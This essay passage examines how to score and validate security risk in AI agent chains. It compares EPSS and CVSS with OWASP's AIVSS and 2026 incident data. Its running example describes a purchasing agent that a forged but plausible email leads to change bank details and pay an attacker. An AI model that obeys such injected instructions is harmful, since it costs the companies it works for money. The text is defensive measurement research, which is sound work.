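For ordinary software, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues designed it in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) to predict exploitation within a year of disclosure. FIRST now publishes daily scores that estimate the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days.

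According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the vendor, the vulnerability's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and whether attack code is public. Training relates these inputs to records of real attacks. The third version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), used 6.4 million observed exploit attempts.

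Researchers check the resulting priorities with two measures, which *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines as follows:

Efficiency = exploited vulnerabilities on the priority list / all vulnerabilities on the list

Coverage = exploited vulnerabilities on the priority list / all exploited vulnerabilities

Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 vulnerabilities, and a team has time to repair 100. If its list includes 30 of the 50, its efficiency is 30 per cent and its coverage is 60 per cent. A random list of 100 would include five on average, so its efficiency would be 5 per cent and its coverage 10 per cent. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* reports that the third version of EPSS beat CVSS on both measures. EPSS also beat CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and a strategy based on Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks.

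That comparison comes from the EPSS project itself, and FIRST does not release the underlying data, model or code. But anyone can download the daily scores, so an outsider with separate records of attacks could test them. The outsider could also check calibration, because EPSS scores are probabilities, unlike CVSS scores. If EPSS is well calibrated, attackers should exploit about 100 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities given a 10 per cent chance.

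Even EPSS estimates only whether a vulnerability will be exploited, not how much harm would result. It also does not account for a particular company's defences. A vulnerability that attackers try constantly can therefore have a high EPSS score even if it causes little loss.

### What is missing for agent chains

A system like EPSS for agent chains would first need shared identifiers. EPSS can combine evidence from many companies because they use the same CVE number for the same software flaw. W2 has no such number, and another company might describe the same weakness in different words. Researchers would need names for types of link, such as "the model alone decides whether a change of payment details is genuine", and rules for deciding which cases fit each type.

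Attacks on agents are also harder to observe. Security software can often recognise an attempt to exploit a known flaw by its technical pattern, but the outsider's email contains only a real invoice number and a polite request. If the theft succeeds, the company may record it as ordinary invoice fraud without mentioning an agent.

Incident counts mean little without the number of agents exposed and attacks attempted. Suppose companies report 20 thefts from agents rated Medium, which received 4,000 hostile emails, and six from agents rated High, which received 200. The theft rates are 5 and 30 per thousand emails, which is the order the scores predicted, although the theft counts alone would make the scores look backwards.

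EPSS avoids part of this problem by predicting only whether anyone will exploit a vulnerability. That is useful for a product with identical copies in thousands of companies. Agents differ in their models, prompts and tools, so a theft from one purchasing agent is much weaker evidence about the risk to another.

### OWASP's 2026 incident data

OWASP has started using incident data in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and describes the August edition as grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for one quarter of the final ranking, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest. ReversingLabs reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases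 and a database of AI harms, and that automated classifiers sorted them. The project's leaders kept the weight of the incident data low so that one year of imperfect data could not override the vote.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this gap to security teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the incident count can't confirm it, since the count would also be low if attackers seldom used the method. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

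The published weights do not fully explain the order. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed on it. If both ranked it second, its average would have been 2 and it would have finished first. OWASP may have combined vote totals and incident counts instead of ranks, or adjusted the order by judgement.

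Excessive agency, giving agents more power or freedom than they need, rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's (2026) press release, Michael Bargury, one of the AIVSS project leads, calls it the risk where expert opinion most clearly matches the record. This supports the view that powerful tools and permissions matter, but it doesn't test whether an agent with an AIVSS score of 9 suffers more harm than one with a 7.

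Sorting incidents by category also loses most information about chains. The purchasing theft could count as prompt injection or excessive agency, but neither label shows that the agent changed a bank account before it paid. A public dataset of similar size, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has the same limitation, although it is unclear whether OWASP used it. Each of its 7,725 entries can list several risk categories and attack techniques, but the summary of its format includes no field for the order of the steps or for what each step supplied to the next.

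Besides attacks on companies, the dataset includes vulnerability disclosures, researchers' demonstrations and individual test probes from security scanners. The program that builds the dataset merges any two entries with the same CVE number and keeps the higher severity. This removes duplicates, but ten thefts through the same published flaw could become one entry. Counting entries would therefore measure how many kinds of problem people had reported, rather than how often those problems caused harm.

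### How scores expire

Wunder and colleagues quote FIRST's definition of the base score, which covers the qualities of a vulnerability that are "constant over time and across user environments". Few qualities of an agent's weakness are constant in this way. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that people can review ordinary software as a fixed object, but an agent produces its behaviour anew each time it runs.

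A model update can change an attack's chance of success without changing the CVSS vector. Suppose a new model follows 5 per cent of hostile emails instead of 30, while the other links of the purchasing chain keep their illustrative rates of 0.5 and 0.8. The chance of theft falls from 0.12 to 0.02, but the chain still scores 6.5 on the entry-link reading because an outsider needs only to send an email. An update could also raise the chance of theft, for example by making the model better at finding ways to complete the tasks it accepts.

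A small change of wording can have a similar effect. If the company changed W2 from "looks genuine" to "quotes a correct invoice number", the rule would be clearer, but an outsider who had seen one invoice could always satisfy it. Connecting a new tool can also complete a previously impossible chain, as when the agent first gained access to the supplier records. The old score would then apply to an attack with a smaller impact.

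Scores can also become outdated when the agent stays the same. Attackers can publish a better forgery, which changes the chance of success, or the scoring system can change. OWASP altered the AIVSS formula between versions 0.5 and 0.8, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. EPSS recalculates its scores every day, which it can do with little effort because its inputs arrive automatically, while most agent scores depend on a person or a test.

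A company should store each score with the agent's configuration and the scoring version, and treat the score as out of date when either changes. Retesting may not show whether the risk has changed. If 12 of 100 test emails succeeded before an update and 6 of 100 succeeded afterwards, the company could not be confident that the update made a difference.

### Publishing scores before anyone has validated them

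The dispute over unvalidated scores has centred on CVSS, but the arguments also apply to agents. Supporters of using imperfect scores point out that teams need some order for repairs. Without a score, a team might start with whichever problem a manager noticed most recently, which is also an unvalidated method. About three quarters of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey found CVSS useful, although most agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. One participant called CVSS the best measure the industry has for communicating severity. Wunder and colleagues also want to improve CVSS instead of discarding it. OWASP's AIVSS team has similarly released a formula with provisional values.

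Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University come closest to the opposite view. According to a summary by Wunder and colleagues, Spring's group argued in 2018 that companies misuse base scores as measures of risk and that the CVSS formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". This criticism supports withholding a score until someone has justified the formula, but companies can still set priorities in the meantime using SSVC, which the group developed later.

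People can also use a published score in ways its designers did not intend. One survey participant complained that clients ask for CVSS scores even where the system is unsuitable, because they know the name. The payment card industry's pass mark of 4.0 shows that a score can become a condition of doing business. If a customer required every agent to score below 7.0 on AIVSS, the purchasing company could pass by lowering two factors by half a point each, without fixing anything.

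The claim that using the scores will produce the missing data is only partly convincing. Companies produced a great many scores after the card industry adopted its threshold, but 16 years passed before Wunder and colleagues published what they believed was the first systematic study of how consistently people score common and serious types of vulnerability. EPSS became possible because organisations also contributed records of what attackers did.

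For now, publishing the assessors' answers with a provisional score seems better than publishing the score alone or nothing. EPSS uses CVSS metrics as inputs, so the answers can help predict attacks even if the standard formula combines them badly. A team can use the provisional scores to decide which agent to examine first, but a half-point difference is a much weaker reason to approve one agent and reject another.

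### What a validation study should record

A validation study would have to follow agents in operation and record their scores before anyone knew the outcomes. Otherwise, assessors who had heard about a theft might score the weaknesses behind it higher. The following records would let researchers test both consistency and prediction.

| Record | Details for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Independent scores | Every answer from at least two assessors, with a repeat some months later |
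| Configuration | Model version, settings, exact prompt, tools and enforced checks, with the date of each change |
| The chain | W1, W2 and W3 in order, and what each supplies to the next |
| Exposure | Number of agents with the chain, emails from outsiders and days before repair |
| Attempts | Every hostile email found and the last link it reached, including failures |
| Harm | Money lost after any recovery, taken from payment records |

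Repair dates matter because acting on a score changes the harm it is supposed to predict. If companies repair High weaknesses within a day and leave Medium ones for a year, most thefts may come from Medium weaknesses. The score would then look useless even though it had helped companies prevent the worst losses. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing harm per day of exposure, or by attacking test copies of agents before the repairs.

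A single company would rarely have enough thefts to study. If its agent received one hostile email a month and 1 per cent of these emails led to a theft, the company could expect one theft about every eight years. A group of 500 similar companies could expect about 60 a year, but they would have to agree on definitions and share information about thefts that many would prefer to keep private.

The study should also compare each new score with simpler alternatives. To find out whether AIVSS predicts harm better than CVSS, researchers would need agents with widely different factor sums. They should also test whether AIVSS does better than counting how many of Meta's three properties each agent has.
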